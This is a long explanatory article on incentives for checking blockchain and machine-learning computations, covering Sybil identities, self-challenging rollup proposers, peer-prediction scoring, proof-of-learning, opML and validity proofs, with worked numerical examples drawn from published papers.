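| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 2.9 | $0.91 | 2 |
| 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 5.8 | $1.81 | 4 |
| 2²² (about 4 million) | 11.6 | $3.61 | 8 |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 46 | $14.27 | 29 |

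With 29 operators, the proofs would cost $301,000 a month, about 14 times as much as the nodes. The extra proving serves only to make identities expensive. A deposit could do the same without the computation, but supporting 29 operators would take roughly 1,000 ETH per identity, because by the paper's figures each ETH on deposit costs only about 1.4 cents an hour in lost interest.

Cheaper nodes also raise the limit, because they reduce a newcomer's disadvantage. An operator that runs its own machine might pay 41 cents an hour instead of $1, which would raise the limit from two operators to five.

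These limits may be too high, because they assume an operator makes every proof from scratch. Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to share some of the work between identities, so that each extra identity would require less of it. They also prove a minimum amount of work that sharing cannot avoid, but this minimum grows only with the logarithm of the trace length, far more slowly than the amounts in the table.

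### A reward that falls beyond a target

The limit doesn't apply if the total reward falls once there are too many identities. In the paper's example, each of *x* identities receives 63 − 2*x* dollars an hour. Thirty operators with one identity each receive $3 and keep $1.09 after costs. If one of them adds a second identity, the payment falls to $1 per identity, and that operator loses 82 cents an hour. A newcomer would lose 91 cents. The network can therefore have 30 independent operators without expensive proofs.

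But fifteen operators with two identities each are also in equilibrium. Each keeps $3.18 an hour, but would keep $3.09 if it dropped an identity and would lose money if it added a third. The network would pay the same $90 an hour for half as many independent checks. This equilibrium would disappear if the payment per identity fell by $2.20 instead of $2 for each identity added, and was still $3 at 30 identities, because each operator would then earn more by dropping its second identity.

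A steep reward is easy to sabotage, though. Under the original formula, two identities beyond the target reduce the payment to zero. An attacker could run one node with two identities for $2.82 an hour and leave all 30 honest operators unpaid. The model also assumes operators act alone, so it doesn't cover 30 operators who secretly share one node.

### Proposers who challenge themselves

Extra identities can also reduce a penalty. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) studies networks in which operators use the same deposit to back several services. In one example, an attack on a service requires 2.33 units of deposit, and the two attackers have 1 and 1.5 units. The protocol takes only as much as the attack required, so each attacker loses 93 percent of its deposit, which is 1.398 units for the larger one. If the larger attacker first moves 0.1 units to a second identity and attacks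 with the other 1.4, it loses 97 percent of that, or 1.36 units, while its accomplice loses more.

On an optimistic rollup, a dishonest proposer may be able to recover much more by challenging its own false result. If the winning challenger receives a share α (alpha) of the proposer's deposit *D*, and the winner is the proposer under another name, the proposer loses only

(1 − α) × *D*

Lee (2025) points out in *Hollow Victory* that this works even if an honest validator has challenged first, because the proposer can open a second dispute with its own account and finish it sooner. Taiwo (2024), in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack’s Fault Proof System*, described a rule that could allow this in the software behind OP Mainnet and Base. Under that rule, the deposit on a losing claim went to a single challenger, the "leftmost" of those who had countered it.

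The rollup still rejects the false result, so the proposer steals nothing. But failed attempts become cheap, and the proposer can keep trying until nobody is checking. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, with a $1 million deposit and $1 billion at risk, a proposer stays honest as long as fewer than one result in 1,001 goes unchecked. If it could recover 90 percent of its deposit, that limit would fall to one in 10,001.

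A proposer without an account among the challengers could instead auction the right to win. In Lee's design, validators who have started a dispute bid for a guarantee that theirs will finish first. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the proposer puts up money that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. If *n* bidders value the reward at slightly different amounts, spread evenly over a range μ (mu), the proposer's average loss is

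(1 − α) × *D* + 2μ / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the winner receives the $100,000 deposit plus $10,000 that the proposer put down for the dispute, and four bidders value this at between $109,000 and $110,000. The winner pays $109,600 on average, so the proposer loses only $400, and with nine bidders the proposer would lose $200. More competition among honest validators therefore helps the dishonest proposer.

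With four bidders, the winner gains $200 on average. Lee assumes that validators will join if this gain exceeds the cost of taking part, but each has only a one-in-four chance of winning. A bidder therefore gains $50 on average, so the auction attracts four bidders only if taking part costs less than that.

### One winner or many?

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any division of the deposit can avoid these problems. They require that when a proposer posts a false result, honest challengers at least cover their costs on average, and the proposer and its accomplices together lose at least a fraction η (eta) of the deposit.

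Suppose there are *N* = 100 challengers, of whom *A* = 20 work with the proposer. Finding the error costs each honest challenger *c*₁ = $900 and disputing it costs *c*₂ = $100. The deposit is $250,000, and the protocol pays out 45 percent of it, or $112,500, and destroys the rest. (These numbers are illustrative.)

If only one challenger can win, the outcome depends on who decides the order of the challenges. When the proposer sells the first place, its accomplice can outbid everyone, because the money goes back to the proposer. Every honest challenger then loses the $900 it spent finding the error.

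Honest challengers can also lose money when an outside party sells the first place, such as the company that assembles the next Ethereum block. They have already spent the $900 when they bid, so winning is worth $112,400 to each of them. Strong competition pushes the price close to that amount, leaving the winner almost nothing to cover the $900. A larger reward only raises the bids. The proof assumes strong competition, so it shows only that the protocol can't guarantee a profit. If enough challengers stayed away, the remaining bidders might pay less.

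A fair draw among the challengers avoids the auction. Each then has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so honest challengers cover their costs only if

α*D* ≥ *N* × *c*₁ + *c*₂

In the example, the payout has to be at least $90,100, so $112,500 is enough. With 200 challengers, it would have to be $180,100.

The alternative is to let everyone who submits a valid challenge win an equal share. The order then hardly matters, so there is little to sell. Each challenger's share has to cover both costs, and the coalition's share must not return too much of the deposit. Both requirements hold if

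*N* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / *D* ≤ α ≤ (1 − η) × *N* / *A*

where α also can't exceed 1. If the coalition has to lose at least 90 percent of the deposit, α must be between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.45, each challenger receives $1,125, which leaves an honest one with $125. The coalition gets back $22,500 and loses $227,500, or 91 percent. Under a fair draw it would lose the same amount on average, but one time in five an accomplice would win the whole payout, and the coalition would lose only 55 percent.

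Lee and colleagues describe an equal split as free of the limit on numbers, because the deposit it requires can be written as

*D* ≥ *A* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂) / (1 − η)

which doesn't contain *N*. In the example this is $200,000. But the formula applies only while accomplices make up more than a fraction 1 − η of the challengers, here 10 percent. Beyond 200 challengers, the 20 accomplices fall below that share, and each new challenger adds another $1,000 to the required deposit. With 500 challengers, an equal split would need a deposit of $500,000 and a fair draw would need $450,100. The advantage of an equal split is that nobody profits from controlling the order, not that it needs a smaller deposit.

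### What if the colluders aren't a minority?

Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers work with the proposer. Nothing in their model ensures this, and in an open network the proposer can register more identities.

Suppose the proposer in the example adds 200 identities. It knows that its result is false, so each new identity costs it only the $100 for a dispute, plus a deposit that it gets back after winning. There are now 300 winners, and each receives $375. The 80 honest challengers lose $625 each. The coalition recovers $82,500 instead of $22,500, so after paying $20,000 for the extra disputes, it is $40,000 better off. Before costs, its loss falls to 67 percent of the deposit, and neither requirement holds any longer.

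A proposer can also bribe verifiers not to report an error. *Calyx* (2025), a design for a privacy-preserving rollup, compares the total cost of these bribes with the value locked on the rollup. Each bribe has to exceed what the verifier would earn by winning the proposer's deposit. If the deposit is $1 million and there are 100 verifiers, bribing them all costs about $100 million, which is worthwhile only if the proposer can steal more than that. *Calyx* therefore recommends a larger deposit or more verifiers as the value at risk grows. But if one party poses as all 100 verifiers, it can win the deposit only once, so a single bribe of just over $1 million is enough.

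The model also assumes that designers know the highest cost a challenger might face. Fees on Ethereum vary, and a dishonest proposer can wait until they are high. If the cost of a dispute rose from $100 to $1,000, the 100 challengers would need $190,000 in total, but the protocol could pay out at most $125,000 without letting the coalition recover too much. Taiwo allowed for such increases by calculating deposits for OP Mainnet's software at a gas price well above the average.

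In the model, each dispute consists of a single move. Lee and colleagues expect the same problems at every stage of a longer dispute, where an honest challenger needs money for further deposits and has to get more than one move onto the blockchain.

Even if all the assumptions hold, an equal split doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma, because the honest challenger who earns $125 from a false result still loses $900 by checking a correct one.

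### Keeping part of the deposit from the winner

A protocol that can't identify the proposer's other accounts can still limit what they recover by destroying part of the deposit. If the designer knows only that colluders are a minority, a safe payout is at most

α ≤ 2 × (1 − η)

To make the coalition lose at least 90 percent of the deposit, the protocol could pay out no more than 20 percent of it. In the example, each challenger would receive $500 from a total of $50,000, which is half of its costs. The deposit would have to double to $500,000 to cover those costs. Burning more of the deposit to deter self-challenges also reduces the payment to honest challengers.

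Arbitrum goes further, paying out only 1 percent of the confiscated money as a bounty. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, challengers who help defeat a false claim share this bounty and get their own deposits back. The rest goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, adds that even the bounty requires a DAO vote. The bounty is small because an attacker could put up the honest side's deposits itself and collect the bounty. At 1 percent, it would recover at most 36 ETH from a forfeited deposit of 3,600 ETH.

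An honest challenger can't earn more than that bounty either, unless the DAO decides to pay more. In Li's model, paying 1 percent of the deposit instead of all of it would make false results a hundred times as common. Challengers on Arbitrum also pay for the computation that a dispute requires.

*AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, by red-swan and michael-oz of the security firm OpenZeppelin, suggests scaling or delaying the reward instead of withholding it. Challengers could receive more of the deposit if the dispute caused little delay, since a proposer who disputes with itself does no harm if nobody has to wait. Alternatively, the protocol could pay challengers after six months, and the DAO could stop the payments if it noticed an attack. Scaling the reward would make attempts at delay expensive, but a proposer who hoped nobody was checking could still attempt theft cheaply.

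Lee proposes two other changes. The protocol could hold the reward until every dispute over the result had ended, so the proposer couldn't win it by finishing its own dispute first. Or challengers could post a hash of their decision and reveal the decision later, which would keep others from copying them. The second change requires extra transactions, and posting a hash may itself suggest that someone has found an error. Neither change stops a proposer from challenging immediately under another name, since it knows before anyone else that its result is false.

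### Paying accomplices to talk

The whistleblower reward in Proof of Diligence has to cover both the expensive dispute and the whistleblower's risk of losing its own deposit. The whistleblower runs that risk because it has to keep posting its group's made-up answer to avoid suspicion. Sheng and colleagues calculate that the reward can be about 15 percent smaller with 100 watchtowers than with ten.

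Sheng and colleagues prove that with such a reward, the only pure equilibrium is for every watchtower to check independently. The proof requires that the watchtowers really are independent and that the group can't punish the whistleblower. They therefore suggest moving watchtowers between rollups at random and creating a new whistleblower contract after each period for claiming bounties, so that the group's agreement can't refer to the contract in advance.

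This doesn't prevent one operator from running several watchtowers. As Anchuri and colleagues point out, an operator that computes the right answer once and uses it for all its identities counts as diligent in that analysis, so a whistleblower would have nothing to report.

*Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) describes a scheme in which, if at least one node raises a justified alarm, every silent node pays a fine and the nodes that raised the alarm share the money. With ten nodes and a fine of $1,000, a node that raises the alarm alone receives $9,000. An attacker who wants all ten to stay silent would have to offer each of them at least $9,000, or $90,000 in total. But if one operator runs all ten nodes, it pays the fines that fund its own reward, so it gains nothing by raising the alarm, and even a very small bribe can keep it silent.

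## Can checkers be paid by comparing their reports?

Rewards and fines for checkers usually depend on the network eventually finding out which result was right. Peer prediction doesn't need that knowledge, because it pays each checker according to how its report compares with other checkers' reports on the same result. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described the method in 2005. It suits tasks that have no answer key, such as students grading each other's work.

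### Why isn't it enough to pay for agreement?

Suppose two checkers, A and B, examine the same result without seeing each other's reports. Checking costs 1. Each receives 3 if their reports match and nothing if they don't. If every result is correct, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B checks | B reports "valid" unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **A reports "valid" unchecked** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

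A earns 1 more by skipping the check, whatever B does. Skipping still earns more if a few results are false. If one result in ten is false and B checks, A can always report "valid" and still match B 90 percent of the time, which earns 2.7 on average, compared with 2 for checking. When B checks, A earns more by checking only if more than a third of results are false. If B always reports "valid", A earns the most by doing the same, however many results are false.

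### Scoring reports with two kinds of flag

*It Takes Two* combines peer prediction with planted markers called flags. A flagged computation is still valid, but a checker can find the flag only by repeating the work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou let checkers report "normal", "flag 1", "flag 2" or "dishonest", so the impossibility theorem for yes-or-no reports doesn't apply.

The worked example is a machine-learning training job divided into stages. Half of the stages carry a flag, and the two kinds of flag are equally common. Each checker repeats a random half of the stages and reports the rest as normal. Repeating a stage costs 1, and identifying a flag costs 2 because it takes a second run. The table gives a checker's score for one stage.

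| Checker's own report | Other reports "normal" | Other reports the same flag | Other reports a different flag | Other reports "dishonest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Normal"** | 2.10 | n/a | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| **A flag** | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| **"Dishonest"** | −2.20 | n/a | 5.80 | 7.40 |

(For a checker who reports "normal" or "dishonest", any flag counts as different.)

Agreeing on a flag scores more than agreeing on "normal" because two checkers are less likely to do it by chance. A lazy checker who always reports "normal" gains 2.10 when the other checker also reports "normal", which happens three times in four, and loses 7.16 when the other reports a flag. Its average score is −0.22. Always naming the same flag loses 0.90 per stage, and always reporting "dishonest" loses 0.20. An honest checker scores 1.03 on average, which leaves 0.28 after the 0.75 cost of checking.

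Zhao, Chen and Zhou found these scores with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Honest reporting must leave a profit of at least 0.2 after any observation, while dishonest reporting and reporting without checking must each lose at least 0.2. Within these constraints, the program makes the largest reward or penalty as small as possible. With more than two checkers, each receives the average of its scores against the others.

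Suitable scores provably exist under three conditions. The other checkers must be honest, and a valid computation must never look dishonest. Each possible observation must also lead a checker to a different forecast of the other checkers' reports. Formally, the table of these forecasts must be an invertible matrix.

Under these conditions, honest computing and honest checking form a pure equilibrium, which a reward for catching errors can't produce. In the example, honest checking is the best choice as long as fewer than 4.5 percent of computations are dishonest. These results come from a calculation, not a trial with real checkers. The paper leaves open how a network should use the reports to decide whether to accept a result.

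Older peer-prediction rules suit this problem poorly. Many use logarithms of probabilities, which grow without limit as cheating becomes rarer. A newer rule based on determinants avoids this, but it needs at least four similar tasks. It also gives the full score to a checker who reports every honest result as "dishonest" and every dishonest one as "honest".

### What if checkers have different costs?

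In setting its scores, *It Takes Two* assumes that checking costs everyone the same amount, which the designer knows. *V3rified* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which each provider knows its own cost and speed, but the client doesn't. The client wants the first answer quickly, and wants several providers to do the same task so that it doesn't depend on one. The client can announce fixed rules for sharing a reward, or hold an auction in which providers state their costs and times.

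Suppose the reward is $100 and two providers have costs of $33 and $67. The reward could cover both, but an equal split pays each $50, so the provider with the $67 cost stays out. Gong and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can always attract more than half of the providers that the reward could cover. Auctions that make honesty the best choice have the same limit.

If the reward could cover many providers, a sliding pay scale attracts up to about 63 percent of them. When there are three answers, the fastest earns a third of the reward, the next a quarter and the slowest a fifth.

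Auctions are better at getting a quick answer. In this model faster providers cost more, and no fixed rule can guarantee both a fast answer and more than one participant. Suppose the budget is $100 and four providers have costs of $10, $15, $20 and $80. The auction can hire the cheapest for $15, the next-lowest cost, and pay the remaining $85 to the $80 provider, which is the fastest. Neither provider gains by misstating its cost.

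*V3rified* doesn't solve lazy checking, because it assumes the client can verify answers with little effort. It also leaves out collusion and assumes providers can't copy each other. In a later conference version, Terzoglou, Gong and colleagues note that real providers would need to sign and encrypt their answers to prevent copying. *V3rified* is still relevant to peer prediction, because peer prediction needs several checkers and may lose some of them if it pays everyone equally.

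### Repeating a training run

Machine learning is a natural use for these schemes because re-running a training job takes a lot of computation, but the second run may not reproduce the first exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different models.

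Proof-of-Learning, an early scheme by Jia and colleagues, accepted small differences. Other researchers then created fake training records that stayed within the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao and colleagues instead remove the randomness by deriving every random choice in the training from a seed that depends on the previous block and the trainer's identity. The trainer posts a hash of the model after each stage, and checkers repeat a random sample of stages.

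To plant a flag, the trainer runs a stage with one of two alternative seeds. There are two because, with only one, a checker who found that the normal seed didn't match could report a flag without a second run. The flagged stage still trains the model. Five checkers repeat the same sample and commit to their reports before revealing them. Three matching reports form a quorum.

A checker earns a bonus for agreeing with a quorum on a flag and nothing for agreeing that a stage is normal. If it disagrees with the quorum, it pays a fine of twice the bonus. Suppose repeating a stage costs $1, the bonus is $12 and 20 percent of stages carry a flag. If everyone else is honest, an honest checker spends an average of $1.20 per stage and earns $2.40 in bonuses. A checker that always reports "normal" loses an average of $4.80 per stage in fines.

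The scheme works less well on a faked stage, which doesn't match any of the three seeds. A checker tries the normal seed and one alternative, then reports the flag for the seed it hasn't tried. So each honest checker in effect reports one of the two flags at random. The trainer has committed to one flag in advance, and the quorum agrees with that flag half the time. With the numbers above, an honest checker loses an average of $1.25 on a faked stage, because checkers in the minority pay the fine. This is affordable only if faked stages are rare.

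Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol on two small image-recognition tasks, each with 1,000 stages. Training took 2,782 seconds on average. Repeating 50 stages took a checker 171 seconds, or 6.1 percent of the training time, so five checkers would add about 31 percent. Each checker also had to receive 14 to 18 percent as much data as the training generated. The protocol caught every attempt to submit a model trained in advance, stolen from someone else or made up, but a trainer who faked only some of the stages sometimes passed.

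These tests measured the cost of checking and the chance of catching a fake, but not whether people paid in this way would do the work. They also ran on one computer, so they don't show whether different machines would produce identical models. The paper suggests requiring high precision and allowing only a tiny tolerance. If honest runs still differed by more than the tolerance, valid stages would look dishonest, which would break one of the conditions in *It Takes Two*.

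### Checking a model's answers

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies the method of optimistic rollups to inference, which is running a trained model on a new input. To make runs repeatable, opML fixes the random seed and replaces ordinary arithmetic with fixed-point numbers or with software that rounds the same way on every machine. Fixed-point numbers can make the model slightly less accurate.

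The virtual machine that settles disputes can hold at most 4 gigabytes, but a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26. The parties therefore start by finding the part of the model where their two runs diverge, which they can do on ordinary graphics processors. They then narrow the dispute to a single instruction within that part.

Without further incentives, opML has the same kind of mixed equilibrium as Mamageishvili and Felten's game. Suppose one answer costs 0.1 cents to compute, the proposer's deposit is $1, a successful fraud is worth $9, and the validator's reward for catching an error and its loss from missing one add up to $1. The proposer then cheats on one answer in 1,000 and the validator checks about 90 percent of answers, so one answer in 10,000 is an undetected error. Zhao, Chen and Zhou criticise opML because both sides keep slacking at a constant rate.

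Their criticism leaves out the attention test that Conway and his co-authors add, which is similar to Mamageishvili and Felten's. In the paper's example, the chance of a test is 0.1 percent and the fine for failing it is $1, so the expected fine equals the 0.1-cent cost of a check. The validator would be indifferent between checking and skipping, so the fine needs to be slightly larger. Conway and his co-authors describe the test as very cheap, but at 0.2 cents per request it costs twice as much as running the model.

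The test is weaker still when the model chooses from a short list of answers. The proposer first posts a hash of its own address and the answer. If the answer were one of 1,000 labels, a lazy validator could hash each label with the proposer's address until one matched, and so learn the answer without running the model.

*Fortytwo* (2025) reports that the company ORA has used opML for millions of inferences without a successful attack. As with rollups, this record doesn't show how many people were checking. *Fortytwo* also describes the usual seven-day challenge period as too long for most applications.

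*VeriLLM* (2025) treats exact checking across different hardware as infeasible, so it compares samples with a tolerance for rounding differences. Checking can be cheaper than generating an answer because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. Choosing the tolerance is difficult. If it is too loose, a provider could save money by running a compressed version of the model without being caught.

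Comparison can also protect training that many computers share. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), the participants who train the model, called miners, combine overlapping pieces of it, and the system compares their results in pairs. In an analysis of 50 miners, training could continue if up to 35 percent of them failed. This is roughly what one would expect if two miners handled each piece, because both would fail about 12 percent of the time, leaving 88 percent of the model intact. The calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply if one operator runs both miners.

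### Copying scores on Bittensor

Bittensor is a network of markets for machine-learning work, in which validators score miners and the scores determine who gets paid. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes an earlier version of the network's payment rules, which gave 41 percent of new tokens to miners, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and the rest to the owner of each market. Validators with larger deposits had more influence on the consensus scores, and validators earned more if their own scores stayed close to the consensus.

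If a validator scored a miner above the consensus ceiling, the protocol reduced the excess when calculating the validator's reward. For example, if the ceiling was 0.3 and the penalty setting was one half, a weight of 0.5 counted as 0.4. A validator who found an excellent miner before anyone else could therefore lose money by giving it a high score.

Copying is attractive under these rules because a copier stays near the consensus without evaluating any miners. Validators have copied one another's scores, so Bittensor hides new scores and reveals them later, which leaves copiers with only old ones. The delay helps most when the ranking of miners changes quickly. If the same miners stay on top for weeks, last week's scores are almost as useful to a copier as today's. Validators can also still share hidden scores privately.

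Old reports are much less useful in *It Takes Two*, because each new computation has its own flags, and knowing where the earlier flags were doesn't help a checker find the new ones. A Bittensor validator, however, judges the same miners repeatedly, so its past scores remain informative.

### What if checkers collude?

The guarantee in *It Takes Two* holds only if most other checkers are honest. The score table also rewards checkers who all give the same report without doing any work.

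| What every checker does | Average profit per stage |
|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.28 |
| Always reports "normal" | 2.10 |
| Always reports the same flag | 6.47 |
| Always reports "dishonest" | 7.40 |

Each of these four is an equilibrium, because a checker who deviated alone would earn less. Honest checking pays the least. The checkers would earn the most if they all reported "dishonest", even though the trainer was honest.

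If about 5 percent of the other checkers always report "dishonest", a checker earns more by joining them than by checking honestly. Each checker who joins makes joining more attractive to the rest.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou answer this objection with a bound on how many rogue checkers the system can tolerate. If the profit margin is δ (delta), the largest reward or penalty is *N* and there are *n* checkers, honest checking remains the best choice with up to

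δ / (2*N*) × (*n* − 1)

rogue checkers. With the example's margin of 0.2 and maximum of 7.4, tolerating even one requires 75 checkers. Different scores can raise the limit, but only to a certain point. The bound covers the worst case, so the system may survive more rogue checkers in practice. It also treats every extra identity as another rogue checker. The authors rely on mining or deposits to make such identities expensive and leave a fuller analysis to later work.

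In a subtler form of collusion, one checker does the work and shares its observations. If most of the other checkers are honest, a copier in the example scores the same 1.03 as an honest checker but avoids the 0.75 cost of checking, so it keeps almost four times as much. Zhao, Chen and Zhou prove that if a rule pays checkers by comparing their reports in pairs and favours agreement, colluders have a reason to report the same thing even when their observations differ.

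They consider this fairly harmless, since somebody in the group has done the work and the network can treat the group as one checker with several votes. But group membership isn't visible to the network, so the network pays for several checks and gets one. They also suggest giving checkers different sets of tasks, so that checkers would have less to copy from each other.

In Proof-of-Learning, colluding checkers can help a dishonest trainer by reporting whichever flag the trainer has committed to. The table shows the chance of catching a trainer who fakes 100 of 1,000 stages when the five checkers repeat 50 of the 1,000.

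| Colluding checkers | Chance of catching one faked stage that they check | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 93% |
| 1 | 31% | about 80% |
| 2 | 12.5% | about 47% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that two colluders would quadruple the number of stages that need checking. Three colluders form a quorum by themselves, so more checking doesn't help. They can also report a flag on every stage and collect the bonus each time, while any honest checker who disagrees pays the fine. With a $12 bonus, that is $24 per stage.

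The protocol lets checkers join freely until all five places are full, so an operator that signs up quickly under several names could take three places whenever it liked. If the protocol instead drew checkers at random from a pool in which one operator held a fifth of the identities, that operator would get three or more places about 6 percent of the time.

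## Do cryptographic proofs remove the problem?

A validity proof addresses the dilemma by making re-execution unnecessary. The proposer posts a short cryptographic proof along with the result, and others can check the proof with little work, however long the computation was.

In Alharby and colleagues' formula, a miner who skips a 3.18-second check every 12 seconds gains 26.5 percent over one who doesn't. If checking a proof took 0.02 seconds, the gain would be less than 0.2 percent. Luu and colleagues assumed that miners check without being paid as long as skipping saves them very little, and validity proofs could keep the saving that small even for heavy computations. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues still applies, because checking a proof costs something. But a validator might spend more on modifying its software to skip the check than it would ever save.

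Rollups that use validity proofs don't need challengers. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof and rejects any result without a valid one, so Jordan wouldn't have to wait a week for a withdrawal. *Best of Both Worlds?* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) puts the wait at minutes or hours.

### How a short proof covers a long computation

*Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a 2015 survey, describes the general method. The prover and the checker translate the program into a circuit or a set of equations. The prover runs the program, records every intermediate value in a transcript, and encodes the transcript as a much longer string. The checker then inspects a few random places in that string.

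The encoding spreads any error across the whole string. Suppose the transcript has only two values, 3 and 5. The prover treats them as points on a straight line and extends it to get 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15. Two different lines share at most one point, so one false value changes almost every entry.

Longer transcripts need curves instead of lines. If the prover encodes a million values as eight million entries, two different curves agree on at most one entry in eight. The chance that they agree on all of 40 random entries is then less than one in 10³⁶. The checker doesn't have the correct curve for comparison, so it tests whether the entries satisfy equations that represent the program's rules, which a false step breaks almost everywhere.

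The prover must commit to the whole string before it learns which entries the checker will inspect, because otherwise it could make up answers that fit. On a blockchain, a hash of the commitment usually selects the entries, so the prover can post everything at once.

### What do proving and checking cost?

For decades such proofs were only theoretical. According to the 2015 survey, early versions would have taken thousands of years to produce a proof. Teutsch and Reitwießner still considered them impractical for most uses in 2017. Lee, Nikitin and Setty later reported in *Replicated state machines without replicated execution* that proving took 10,000 to 10 million times as much computation as running the program. Their system, Piperine, saved money on payments only if the proof replaced re-execution by more than 10,000 nodes.

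Proving has since become much faster. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. In 2025 the company Succinct used 200 graphics cards to prove 93 percent of 10,000 Ethereum blocks in real time, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Axiom has since proved 99 percent of 7,200 blocks within 9.7 seconds on four newer cards. ZKsync averaged 35 seconds per block on a single card in 2025. By October 2026 it could prove 99 percent of blocks in under 10 seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

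Coutinho and Teixeira calculate the costs for BOB, a rollup that produces a block of about 5 million gas every two seconds and posts a result every 12 hours. They assume that proving a block costs 33 cents and that checking a proof on Ethereum uses 500,000 gas. The table combines these figures with Anchuri and colleagues' estimate that running an Arbitrum node costs $1 an hour, and with the gas price Jordan paid, 12 gwei per unit.

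| Task, for 12 hours of BOB's blocks | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Re-executing the blocks on one node | $12 |
| Proving the blocks | $7,100 |
| Checking a single combined proof on Ethereum | 0.006 ETH ($19) |
| Re-executing the blocks on Ethereum | 1,300 ETH |

Proving costs about 600 times as much as re-executing once, but re-executing the blocks on Ethereum would use more than 200,000 times as much gas as checking the proof.

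The 33-cent figure is an estimate from September 2025 and may already be too high. It comes to about 0.14 cents per payment for a block full of plain payments, while ZKsync advertises proofs for as little as 0.01 cents per payment.

### Can Ethereum's validators stop re-executing blocks?

The Ethereum Foundation wants validators to check proofs too. *EIP-8025* (Von Daniels, 2026) explains that a block of 600 million gas would then take about as long to check as one of 60 million. A higher gas limit would therefore no longer make skipping verification more attractive.

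*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) proposed making proofs optional at first. Validators who opted in would check about three proofs per block, each from a different proof system. Once validators with a large majority of the deposits were comfortable checking proofs, Ethereum could raise the gas limit beyond what ordinary hardware can re-execute.

*EIP-8025* (Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues, 2025), the current draft of the optional stage, is more cautious. Volunteers make the proofs, and nodes that check them still re-execute every block, so this stage would test the technology without removing the dilemma. Von Daniels also points out that a validator that waits for a late proof could lose its reward for voting on time, so it does better to re-execute the block instead.

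Even this first step has met resistance. In September 2026, the Ethereum Foundation ranked proposals for the Hegotá upgrade and placed optional proofs among those it expected to ship (*EF Protocol*, 2026). The upgrade's official list, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), now shows the proposal as declined and gives no reason. The Foundation's long-term plan, also titled *EF Protocol* (2026), makes proofs mandatory in the fourth or fifth upgrade after Glamsterdam. On its most ambitious schedule, the fifth would arrive in December 2029.

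A trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, produced more than 36,000 proofs, each in six to seven seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026). The engineer running it told validators to keep executing blocks and not to base votes on the proofs yet.

Mandatory proofs wouldn't show which validators had checked them, so a validator could still copy the majority's vote, but it would save very little. The draft allows up to four proofs per block of at most 400 kilobytes each, so the validator would avoid downloading at most 1.6 megabytes per block and running a few quick checks.

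### Who pays the prover?

With validity proofs, most of the work moves from the checkers to the prover. The draft by Wedderburn and colleagues includes no payment for provers. Gold hopes that some people will prove blocks at home, on equipment that costs at most $100,000 and draws no more than 10 kilowatts. Wedderburn and colleagues warn that proving could become concentrated among fewer parties even as more people check.

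On rollups, the company that orders the transactions usually runs the prover and pays for it out of user fees. Coutinho and Teixeira estimate that proving all of BOB's blocks would cost about $5.2 million a year. A company that stops proving can halt withdrawals, but it can't get a false result accepted.

Letting anyone make the proofs creates a new incentive problem, because only the first valid proof earns the reward. Suppose 100 provers compete for a reward of 4, and each proof costs 1 to make. In the mixed equilibrium, each prover makes a proof about 4 percent of the time. The network gets 3.9 proofs on average when it needs one, and about 2 percent of the time it gets none. On average, the provers break even.

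Coutinho and Teixeira's formula gives about 20 proofs instead of 3.9, and more as the number of provers grows. That can't be an equilibrium, because the provers would together spend 20 to earn 4. The error is that the formula multiplies the cost, but not the reward, by the chance that a prover takes part. Their broader point still holds, because competing provers use up the reward on duplicate proofs.

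### Who looks for bugs?

A validity proof is only as reliable as the mathematics and software behind it. Kadianakis warns that someone who could forge a proof could create tokens from nothing or steal funds. Many proof systems rely on unproven conjectures, and mathematicians have recently disproved some of them. A system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, making forgery about a million times easier. Kadianakis set a target of 100 bits without such conjectures by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. Axiom reports 100 bits for its four-card prover.

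The program being proved can also be wrong. If it breaks the blockchain's rules, a prover can make a valid proof of a false result. Succinct's proof system for rollups uses a program called Kona, which many rollups also use to settle disputes. Optimism's *kona client* lists two required updates to Kona. One was a critical security fix, and the other corrected faults that could make its results wrong.

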